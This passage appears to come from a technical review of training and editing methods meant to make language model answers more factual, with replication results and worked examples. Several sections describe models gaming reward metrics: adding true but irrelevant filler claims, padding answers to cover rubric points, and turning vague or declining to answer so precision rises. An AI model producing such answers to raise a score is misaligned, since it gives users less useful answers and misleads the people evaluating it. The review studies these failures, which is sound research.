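| FactGRPO | A variant of GRPO | Precision and relevance, with $\lambda$ set to 0 as in the released code |
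| FAITH | PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows |

None of the published results fully replicated in the original set-ups. FLAME again improved precision, but its win rate against a conventionally trained model was 37.7%, compared with the 51.2% that Lin and colleagues reported. The reproduction had to use different reward models and a newer judge, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The claim that FLAME improves precision without reducing helpfulness therefore remains in doubt.

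KnowRL's released model shows how a score can rise while the number of correct answers falls. On a set of 500 short factual questions, its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share it declined to answer rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

FactAlign's released model did better. On 190 LongFact prompts, it made about 45 claims per answer, almost the same as before training, but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. So rewarding F1@K can reduce errors without shortening answers. A retrained version scored 2.6 points lower on F1@100 than its starting model. This version was based on a smaller model and trained without the general preference data that the original method mixes in.

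The table below shows the biography results for the common base model. For the last two columns, a language model first removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
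| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

Across biographies, general factual prompts and two sets of short questions, only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, both after the filter. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in F1@20, and FAITH, whose answers are mostly a single word, gained precision.

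FAITH's short answers gave it the highest precision on biographies but by far the lowest F1@20. Its reward can't be the main reason they are short, because the average biography had already shrunk from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual prompts, short answers gave FAITH the lowest precision, 0.101, because most of them contained no claims and the metric counts those as 0. Excluding the answers without claims raises its precision to 0.781, so whether the least informative model ranks first or last depends on how the metric treats empty answers.

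Accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell from 42% to 23% with FactGRPO and to 17% with FAITH. The reproduction links both drops to training that changed the format of the models' answers.

These results don't refute the original papers, because most of the training runs were much smaller. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with the 21.2 and 19.5 that Chen and colleagues reported. The number of supported claims fell instead of rising, but nearly all of the fall on biographies came from the preparatory fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues saw a similar dip at that stage, and reinforcement learning later more than made up for it. A longer run might have done the same here. Each method also had only one training run, so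 the variation between runs is unknown.

### True claims about something else

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* uses "filler claims" for claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt. One FactGRPO model, prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, generated a disclaimer that it might have no information about him. The rest of the answer stated that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. For a prompt about a humorist called Shaolin, the same model generated a description of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

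These answers come from a run without the relevance term, but the precision term itself creates the incentive. If the model outputs only a statement that it has no information about Suarez, it makes no claims, so the term is 0, the same as for a biography in which everything is false. Adding ten true facts about garden design raises the term to 0.91. Refusing was a safe choice under the all-or-nothing reward, but under this term the model scores higher if it refuses and then adds true facts about something else.

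Relevance can add at most 0.1 to the reward, which is too little to outweigh the gain from adding filler claims. In a second run with the relevance term, the judge preferred the model's answers about a third of the time, so the term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. The two runs scored within two points of each other on the long answers, and the reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

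It is less clear that training made the filler worse. Among the models that answer at length, 36% to 46% of biographies contained at least one filler claim, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The relevance filter lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for FactGRPO, but on Alpaca-Fact it lowered FactGRPO's precision more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. So filler raises the reward, but this short run gives only weak evidence that the model learned to produce more of it. The falling win rates that Chen and colleagues reported are better evidence, since they come from full training runs.

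The filter removes too many claims. Two annotators checked a sample of its decisions. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant but only 55% of its decisions to remove one as irrelevant. The true drops in precision are therefore probably smaller than measured.

### Evidence and the choice of $K$

Changing the evidence moved the scores more than changing the training method. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that answers at length. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so a reward based on Wikipedia would count many true details as errors,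 which could push a model towards the well-known facts that an encyclopedia is sure to include.

The choice of $K$ had a similar effect on F1@K. VeriScore sets $K$ to a median over the models being compared, so a few terse models can lower the standard of detail for all the others. For biographies, $K$ was 29 when a single model's answers were scored alone and 5 when the comparison included five versions of FAITH. With the lower $K$, the untrained model's F1@K for the same biographies rose from 0.33 to 0.44, and FAITH's rose from 0.03 to 0.16. The researchers fixed $K$ at 20 to keep it from depending on the comparison, but FactGRPO's one significant gain disappears if $K$ is 23.

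### When the reward is for coverage

Models add filler when a reward counts true claims regardless of whether they are relevant. A developer could instead write a list of points that a good answer should cover, called a rubric, and reward the model for covering them. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that if this is the whole reward, an extra sentence may earn credit for another point and is rarely penalized, because only about 9% of the rubric points in the paper's data describe something the answer should avoid.

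After training on about 12,500 medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B covered 35.7% of rubric points, weighted by importance, up from 22.6%. But its answers became almost four times as long and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model gave a reasonable answer, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started again with largely the same advice, repeating this several times before the text broke off mid-sentence.

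Their remedy, FORK, adds a precision score to the reward. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a model matches them to the points in the rubric. Each point has one unit of credit, which is divided equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a third. Sentences whose total credit falls below a cut-off count as unnecessary. The precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and the recall $C$ is the weighted share of points covered. The reward combines them as

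$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to coverage. Because the reward also includes precision, an unnecessary sentence lowers it. If an answer covers 40% of the rubric and five of its ten sentences are good, $F_1$ is 0.44. Adding ten useless sentences would reduce $F_1$ to 0.31, while a reward based on coverage alone would stay at 0.40.

The table shows the results for medical questions. The lengths are probably in characters. If so, the answers in the second row nearly fill the 2,000-token limit.

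| Reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Coverage, with two rules against padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

Adding "every part is needed" to the rubric as one more point had little effect, presumably because covering several other points raised the reward more than meeting that one. Training with a reward based only on a judge's preference prevented most of the padding, and the resulting model won almost as often as FORK but covered fewer points.

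How the two scores are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues averaged precision and coverage instead of using $F_1$, precision rose slightly to 55.3%, but coverage dropped to 26.2%. In an average, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Chen and colleagues' reward also adds its terms together, so enough true claims can make up for losing the relevance bonus.

FORK did not make the answers more accurate than the untrained model's. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training for coverage and 4.81 after training with FORK. The improvement over the untrained model was mainly in completeness and safety. The win rates depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. One variant of FORK, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, won 20.7% of comparisons under the main instructions and 88.6% under another set,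 so the main instructions evidently penalize length much more. FORK with $\beta = 1$ did well under both (68.0% and 84.8%).

### The birthday under a detail term

A detail term can stop a model from leaving out facts it probably knows. In the earlier short biography of Einstein, the four claims have probabilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of being right. Under the precision term alone, the model should drop the exact date of birth, because the expected value is 0.675 without it and 0.64 with it. If the detail weight is above about 0.3, the model should keep the date. Chen and colleagues tested weights only up to a third of that, and their largest weight already brought back the filler.

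But no detail weight makes the exact date score higher than the year. Replacing "14 March 1879" with "1879" leaves the number of claims at four and raises the expected number of supported claims from 3.2 to 3.7, so the precision and detail terms both go up. "The 19th century" would score just as well as the year. Because the detail term counts supported claims, a larger weight discourages leaving claims out, but it also rewards filler and strengthens the incentive to make claims less specific.

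The relevance term could favour the exact date, since a judge who sees two biographies side by side may prefer the more specific one. Chen and colleagues did not measure specificity, so their results don't show whether this happened. A list of expected facts is a more direct remedy. Li and colleagues reward a model both for making true claims and for covering facts relevant to the question, and they base the list on what the original model can already state correctly. If the list contains Einstein's full date of birth and the judge is strict, "the 19th century" gets no credit for coverage. It still counts as a true claim, so it may be a safe answer for a model that is unsure of the day.

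## Making uncertain claims broader instead of deleting them

Developers can also leave a model as it is and edit its answers afterwards. If the model writes a biography of Einstein but has low confidence in his date of birth, a program can delete the date or replace it with a broader claim, such as the year.

### Deleting claims to meet a target

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method that deletes claims until an answer is likely to contain no errors. The all-or-nothing reward also requires an answer to have no errors, but with conformal factuality the developer chooses how often answers have to meet that standard, for example 80% of the time.

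GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into claims. Each claim got a score, the program deleted those that scored below a threshold, and GPT-4 merged the rest into a new text. The most successful scoring method, a form of sampling agreement, had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many contained the claim.

To calibrate the threshold, the developer checks every claim in a few answers by hand and finds, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. Suppose nine answers need thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For an 80% chance of removing every false claim from a new answer, the developer uses the eighth lowest, 0.70. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other nine, the threshold its answer needs is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. There is therefore an 80% chance that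 it is among the eight lowest, in which case 0.70 is high enough.

In general, with $n$ checked answers and an acceptable failure rate of $\alpha$, the developer uses the $k$th lowest threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the chance that a new answer contains no false claim is then at least $1-\alpha$. This is an average over prompts, so answers about obscure people can fail more often if answers about famous people fail less. It is also an average over possible sets of checked answers. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 prompts per dataset and calibrated on half of them, and the share of correct answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

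### An empty answer meets any target

The proof assumes that an answer with no claims counts as correct. Otherwise, there might be no threshold high enough for some answers. But the assumption also means that a program that deletes every claim meets any target.

The guarantee holds even for random scores, which Mohri and Hashimoto use as a baseline. But poor scores require a higher threshold, which removes more true claims along with the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the resulting answers may be uninformative or even empty, so a developer has to measure usefulness separately.

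With the agreement score, the share of biographies without errors rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the biographies lost around half of their claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the share of correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, while the answers lost a quarter of their claims. The gain was similar on mathematics problems, where the answers lost only a tenth of their claims.

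GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave an exact date of birth and a city, and the edited version omits both. The proof works for any series of increasingly broad answers, so the theory would have allowed a compromise such as the decade of his birth, but the program that Mohri and Hashimoto tested can only delete claims.

### Vaguer statements as larger sets of answers

When an answer consists of a single claim, deleting that claim leaves no answer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) replace such a claim with a vaguer one. Much like Carnap and Bar-Hillel, they treat a statement as the set of possibilities in which it is true. If the question is which US city is the largest, "Los Angeles" allows one answer, "a coastal city" allows many, and "I don't know" allows all of them. The most populous city is New York, so "Los Angeles" is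 false and "a coastal city" is true.

The method has five steps:

1. Llama 3 8B answers the question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o lists the distinct answers, and a program counts how many samples gave each one.
3. Starting from the most common answer, GPT-4o adds the answers closest in meaning until the set covers a chosen number of the samples, from 20 to 100. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if more samples gave 2016.
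4. GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the others.
5. A calibration step on questions with known answers determines how many samples the set has to cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

DRAG also merges samples, but it looks for a claim consistent with all of them, while this method lets the developer choose how many samples the claim should cover.

The fourth step is the most fragile. GPT-4o often ignored sets that contained wrong answers, so the prompt presents each set as the belief of someone who may be mistaken. In a manual check of 53 claims, the claims covered 91% of the answers they were supposed to cover, but about a fifth of the answers they covered should have been excluded. Because of these mistakes, a broader claim does not always follow from a narrower one, and the error rate might not fall steadily as the sets grow. Jiang and colleagues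 therefore use a calibration method that tests each set size separately.

### Exceeding GPT-4o by being less specific

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, and GPT-4o answers only 38.2% correctly. As the answer sets grew, the rewritten answers from Llama 3 8B became more accurate and eventually overtook GPT-4o. (Jiang and colleagues describe this as a 7B model beating GPT-4o, but the model in the experiments has 8 billion parameters.) Accuracy also rose steadily on Natural Questions. Declining to answer the least certain questions worked much less well on SimpleQA and did not consistently improve accuracy on Natural Questions.

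One SimpleQA question asks where the singer Pepi Litman was born. Llama's most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. A broader version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The still broader "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was correct, but the reader learns little more from it than the country.

Jiang and colleagues measured this loss using the probability a model assigned to each claim, counting less probable claims as more informative. They masked people's names so that information the model had learned about those people wouldn't affect the estimate. On both sets of questions, measured informativeness fell steadily as the claims covered more samples. Prompting Llama to make its answers vaguer was worse, because Llama tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

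The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence of which model knows more. The grader accepts any answer consistent with the reference, and its instructions list "Something" as acceptable when the reference is "Lion". A model that always answered "something" would therefore also beat GPT-4o. The small model's score also depended on GPT-4o, which did the grouping and rewriting. The guarantee can be weak as well. The preprint's accuracy targets for SimpleQA ranged from 5% to 45%, so even the strictest allows more than half of the answers to be wrong.

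Accuracy on the test questions stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers. This suggests that the answers are no broader on average than the target requires, but individual answers can still be trivially true because the grader counts such answers as correct.

Drawing 100 samples per question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on about 3,800 of the rewritten claims to rewrite a single claim to match a requested level of confidence. The new model raised the factual precision of biographies. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. For a man supposedly born on 8 May 1994, it gave the year at the middle level, but at the highest level it wrote that his birthday "is not a typical or common birthdate". It changed the number of one-day internationals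 a cricketer had played from 10 to "a positive integer", and replaced another person's date of birth with a statement that no information about it was available. The cricketer's rewrite is true but useless. The original claims don't imply that the first man's birthday is uncommon or that information about the other person's is unavailable, so those two rewrites are not broader versions of them.

### A ladder for each claim

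In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose Selective Abstraction, a method that broadens the uncertain claims in long answers. They motivate it with an incident from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was wrong by almost two decades, but it would have been true without the words "very first". Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the error.

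The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims, each with one subject and one fact. It then rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly broad versions, each of which should follow from the one before. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The last option is to leave the claim out. The model rates each version, and the program selects the most specific one whose rating is above the threshold. Finally, the model turns the selected claims back into continuous text.

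Suppose the model rates Einstein's birthday at 50 for the day, 80 for the month and 100 for the year, the same as the agreement levels in the earlier example. With a threshold of 70, the biography would give March 1879, and with a threshold of 90 it would give 1879. Deletion would leave out the date in both cases. This rule, like Ellinger and Groh's, would never broaden the date to the 19th century, because the year already passes.

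The method works only if each claim in a ladder is broader than the previous one and implied by it. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96% met both conditions. They also instruct the model to rate a broader claim B at least as high as the claim A that implies it, which writes the inequality $P(A) \le P(B)$ into the prompt.

### Counting the people who fit a claim

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many entities a claim could describe. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all entities of the same type as the subject, and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the subset that fits claim $c$, the information in the claim is

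$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log |\mathcal{E}|}$$

A claim scores 0 if it fits everyone, such as "Alan Turing was a person", and 1 if it fits only one person. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The broader claim fits almost seven times as many people but keeps about 70% of the information.

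When the most specific answer leaves only one possibility, this formula is the same as the one Ellinger and Groh used for dates and places. Applied to a whole biography, it gives broader claims less credit, which F1@K does not do.

The formula assumes a uniform prior, in which every person on the list is equally likely to be the subject. Goren and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Readers usually know something about the subject already, which changes how much they learn from a claim. A reader who knows that someone was born in England starts with only 135,340 candidates, so "born in London" scores 0.16 and "born in England" scores 0. The formula also scores rare facts highly whether or not anyone wants them, as Core does but VITAL does not.

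The counts are also noisy. An automated agent gets them by querying Wikidata. Goren and colleagues compared its results for 500 claims with those of an AI agent that could search the web. The two scores differed by less than 0.05 for about half of the claims, but the average difference was 0.135, which is more than the difference between the scores for London and England. Totals over many claims should be more reliable, because the errors only slightly favoured one direction.

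### Broadening compared with deleting

Goren and colleagues define the coverage of an edited answer as its total information divided by that of the original answer. They define risk as the share of the edited answer's claims that Wikipedia does not support. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage, and a smaller area under the curve means a better trade-off.

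The table gives that area, multiplied by 100, for deleting uncertain claims and for broadening them. The prompts come from the FActScore biographies and LongFact.

| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, broadening | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
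| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Broadening did better in every case. On average, it reduced the area by 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for LongFact.

The advantage was smaller over a simpler method, in which the model freely rewrites or removes the details of each uncertain claim without a ladder. Selective Abstraction's area was 7.13% smaller for biographies and 8.28% smaller for LongFact, and for gpt-oss-120b's biographies there was practically no difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting claims at all. (The biography average is approximate, because one of the values behind it, for gpt-oss-20b, lies outside its own confidence interval.)

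Other baselines produce one edited answer instead of a curve, so Goren and colleagues compared them with Selective Abstraction at the same coverage. The table shows how many percentage points higher the baselines' risk was than Selective Abstraction's, averaged over the five models.

| Baseline | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer at a level of detail that fits the model's uncertainty | 12.0 | 9.6 |
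| Model revises its whole answer once | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Model revises its whole answer four times | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Model checks its own answer (Chain-of-Verification) | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| DRAG, adapted to long answers | 16.2 | 26.1 |

Adding a confidence threshold to the prompt did not help. The two models tested this way gave answers with similar risk and coverage at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%.

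Part of the measured gain from broadening could come from measuring risk as the share of claims that are false but coverage as the amount of information. Suppose deletion leaves two exact claims worth 0.4 units of information each, one true and one false. Broadening leaves the same false claim and four broad true ones worth 0.1 units each. Both answers contain 0.8 units, half of them false, but the risk is 50% for the first and 20% for the second. Weighting risk by information would make it 50% for both.

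### Errors that the model is confident about

False claims with high ratings stay at full detail. Qwen3-4B wrote a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey in which 59% of the claims had no support. With a threshold of 99, Selective Abstraction cut this to 18% and kept 28% of the information. But the edited text still contained the false claim that he was the 14th pick in the 2009 draft (he was the seventh). Broadening fails here for the same reason that fine-tuning failed to correct the birth year Gemma gave for Harold Urey.

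The quality of the confidence score therefore matters a great deal. Goren and colleagues compared three scores on gpt-oss-120b's biographies by how often a correct claim scored higher than an incorrect one. The rate was 74% for the model's stated confidence and 69% for the best score based on token probabilities. It was only 35%, which is worse than chance, for the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether a claim is true or false. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 44, 52 and 69 respectively.

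Broadening still beat deletion by about 27% when both used token probabilities, so its advantage does not depend on using the best confidence score. Goren and colleagues did not test agreement between sampled answers because they wanted a score they could compute from a single answer.

They also offer a way to choose the threshold from a set of checked answers, much like the calibration step in conformal factuality. It targets the share of claims that are false, instead of the share of answers with any false claim. In their tests, the actual share was usually close to the target. But leaving a claim out always counts as safe, so this procedure does not guarantee useful answers either.

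### Choosing the level from evidence

A system that retrieves documents can check claims against them instead of relying on the model's confidence. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called compositional selective specificity. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports each claim and one broader version of it. The method keeps the original claim if it passes its threshold. Otherwise, it uses the broader version if that passes, and omits the claim if neither does.

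In the edited answers, a supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 if it has been made broader, an omission scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1. The utility is the average score over all the original claims. Huang and colleagues calibrate the method by finding the pair of thresholds that gives the highest utility on a separate set of answers. They consider only pairs for which they can be reasonably confident that at most 10% of the remaining claims are unsupported.

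The table shows results for GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The last column is an estimate based on the reported share of specificity each method kept, in which a broader claim also counts as 0.6.

| Method | Claims left | Supported (%) | Utility | Broadened claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.30 | 0.846 | 0 |
| Declining whole answers | 7,365 | 98.25 | 0.607 | 0 |
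| Deleting claims | 10,823 | 98.77 | 0.902 | 0 |
| Broadening, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.34 | 0.852 | 2,110 |
| Broadening, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.65 | 0.913 | 260 |

With calibrated thresholds, the method did little more than restore about 260 of the deleted claims in a broader form, adding roughly 245 supported claims and 17 unsupported ones. The gain over deletion is small because most of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct. It doesn't depend much on counting each broader claim as 0.6, since these answers would still score slightly higher than those with deletions if a broader claim counted as only 0.1. However, the score gives the same credit to any broader version, whether it states the year or only the century.

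Huang and colleagues warn that people could misuse such methods to make a weak system look trustworthy by making it vague. In one of their smaller tests, on 140 LongFact prompts, the version with fixed thresholds kept 721 claims, and the evidence supported 99.6% of them. But its specificity score implies that about 686 of those claims had been broadened. The version with calibrated thresholds kept 724 claims and broadened only about 29, and the evidence supported 99.3%. Someone who looked only at precision would choose the version that broadened nearly every claim. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting precision together with how much specificity the answers keep and how much of that specificity the evidence supports.

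### Details that the reader needed

Even a sound ladder can end in a claim too vague to be useful. When gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the claims had no support. With a threshold of 98, Selective Abstraction reduced this to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. One remaining sentence describes Cukor as "an older adult" at the end of his life. In an edited example of personal advice, a friend who hasn't replied "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". The prompt for the final rewriting step includes an instruction to leave out vague statements, but the model evidently doesn't always follow it.

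Editing claims separately can also make a true claim misleading. An answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for research into the disease ALS, originally stated that the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. Editing with a threshold of 90 removed the larger figure and left only the claim that the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s. A reader would probably conclude that it raised about a fortieth of the real amount. Goren and colleagues checked 114 links between dependent claims in ten biographies and found that editing left only 4 unclear. But that check tests whether a claim remains understandable, so it might not catch a misleading figure like this one.

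To test whether the edited answers are more useful overall, Goren and colleagues compared 100 of them with the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access, judged each pair three times without being told which answer was edited. By majority vote, it preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict in 25, but the result is still mainly evidence of a language model's preferences.

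The result also depended on which model wrote the answers:

| Model that wrote the answer | Edited answer preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest relative improvement on the risk-coverage curve for biographies, at 36%, yet it was the only model whose original answers won more often than the broader versions. Its original answers contained few errors, so in many pairs the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. For a model this accurate, a large relative reduction in risk may not be worth the lost detail.

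The judge had to choose the more useful answer without knowing what the reader wanted it for. "March 1879" is as good as the exact date for someone who wants to know how old Einstein was when he published the theory of relativity, but someone who wants to celebrate his birthday needs the day.

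## Rewarding text by how well it helps a reader predict

Whether "March 1879" is precise enough depends on the question a reader wants to answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases a training reward on this idea. A model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward depends on how good the forecast is.

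### Scoring the forecast

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what turned out to be true. The rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Band and colleagues use the log score, which is strictly proper:

$$R = \ln f(y)$$

Here $f(y)$ is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer $y$. The loss is $-R$, which is 0 for a reader who was certain and right and grows without limit as $f(y)$ approaches 0.

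Suppose a question has four possible answers. Given the information available to the model, the first has a 70% chance of being right and the others 10% each. The table shows the expected loss for a reader who believes the text as written.

| What the text tells the reader | Reader's forecast (%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 |
| 70% for the first answer | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.94 |
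| 97% for the first answer | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.40 |
| 80% that it is one of the first two | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 1.19 |

Bluffing is slightly worse than saying nothing. The reader gains a little in the 70% of cases where the first answer is right, but has a loss of 4.61 in each of the others. The coarser claim in the last row would get a higher agreement score than the first answer because it is more likely to be true (80% against 70%), but the specific claim gets a better log score when it is stated with an accurate 70% confidence.

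The same calculation works for Einstein's birthday. Suppose the ten hypothetical samples reflect the real odds, so that 14 March 1879 has a 50% chance of being right, 15 March 30% and 14 April 20%. If a reader treats all the dates left open as equally likely, the expected losses are:

| Text | Which day? | Which year? | Which century? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three dates with their probabilities | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
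| "1879" | 5.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "The 19th century" | 10.51 | 4.61 | 0 |

The semantic entropy of the ten samples is also 1.03. Cutting every sample to the year would reduce the entropy to 0 but raise the loss to 5.90 for a reader who needs the day. A reader who wants only the century loses nothing from the vaguest text, so the reward discourages vagueness only to the extent that the questions require detail.

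### Training a model on a simulated reader

Band and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers, and turned each into a request for a paragraph. One request is for a paragraph about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship (*Treasure Island*).

The first training step teaches the model to state its confidence. Llama 2 7B wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests, and Claude 2 merged each set into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how many of the eight contained each claim. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs. The model therefore first learns to hedge according to how often its samples agree, but the later reward does not depend on that agreement.

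The second step is reinforcement learning on 40,000 more questions. Asking people for that many forecasts would be too expensive, so two smaller models imitate a reader. One lists the answers to the question found in the paragraph, and the other estimates the probability of each based on the paragraph. They learned this from forecasts by Claude, which was told to rely on the paragraph and ignore its own knowledge. The reward is the log score of the resulting forecast, with a penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1 and another if the model being trained moves too far from the one produced by the first step.

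The main comparison model, also based on Llama 2 7B, was rewarded for correct answers and had no training in stating confidence. The table shows accuracy in per cent and expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged across groups of forecasts with similar confidence. Neither SciQ, a set of science exam questions, nor the biographies were part of the training.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: error | SciQ: accuracy | SciQ: error | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: error |
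|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rewarded for correct answers | 63.3 | 0.367 | 56.1 | 0.439 | 39.9 | 0.601 |
| Llama, after the first step | 61.0 | 0.166 | 54.9 | 0.313 | 44.5 | 0.301 |
| Llama, after both steps | 64.7 | 0.108 | 56.9 | 0.213 | 46.8 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 78.0 | 0.220 | 66.2 | 0.338 | 71.8 | 0.282 |

The first and last rows make the method look better than it is. Band and colleagues assign a confidence of 100% to text from models that weren't trained or prompted to hedge, so those models' calibration error equals their error rate. Almost any sensible hedging would improve on that. The two middle rows show the effect of the scoring rule more clearly. The second step reduced the calibration error on TriviaQA by about a third and raised accuracy by nearly four points. GPT-4 also did much better when its prompt included eight examples of hedged summaries, with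 an accuracy of 80.4% and a calibration error of 0.119 on TriviaQA.

One question was what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, which is the silencer. The comparison model credited him with the Maxim machine gun without expressing doubt. The model trained on the scoring rule gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. This answer is poor, but a reader who relied on it would at least have considered the silencer.

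### Vague sentences that cost nothing

In the biographies, even the first training step raised accuracy by more than four points over the comparison model. Band and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to a higher proportion of less "precise" claims that are still correct. They don't report claim counts or measure specificity, so it is unknown how much this contributed, but the printed examples fit the explanation. The comparison model's biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives a year of birth and dates for each stage of his career, several of them wrong. The fully trained model's biography contains no dates, and its final claim, expressed as certain, is that he had a profound impact on Formula 1.

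The reward doesn't discourage such sentences, because each training paragraph is tested on only one question. The paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel divides confidence among several possible titles, then adds that "this classic tale has become beloved by generations of readers", whichever book it is. This addition doesn't change the reader's forecast, so it doesn't lower the reward. The training requests also contain the question, which shows which detail has to be specific, whereas a request for a biography doesn't.

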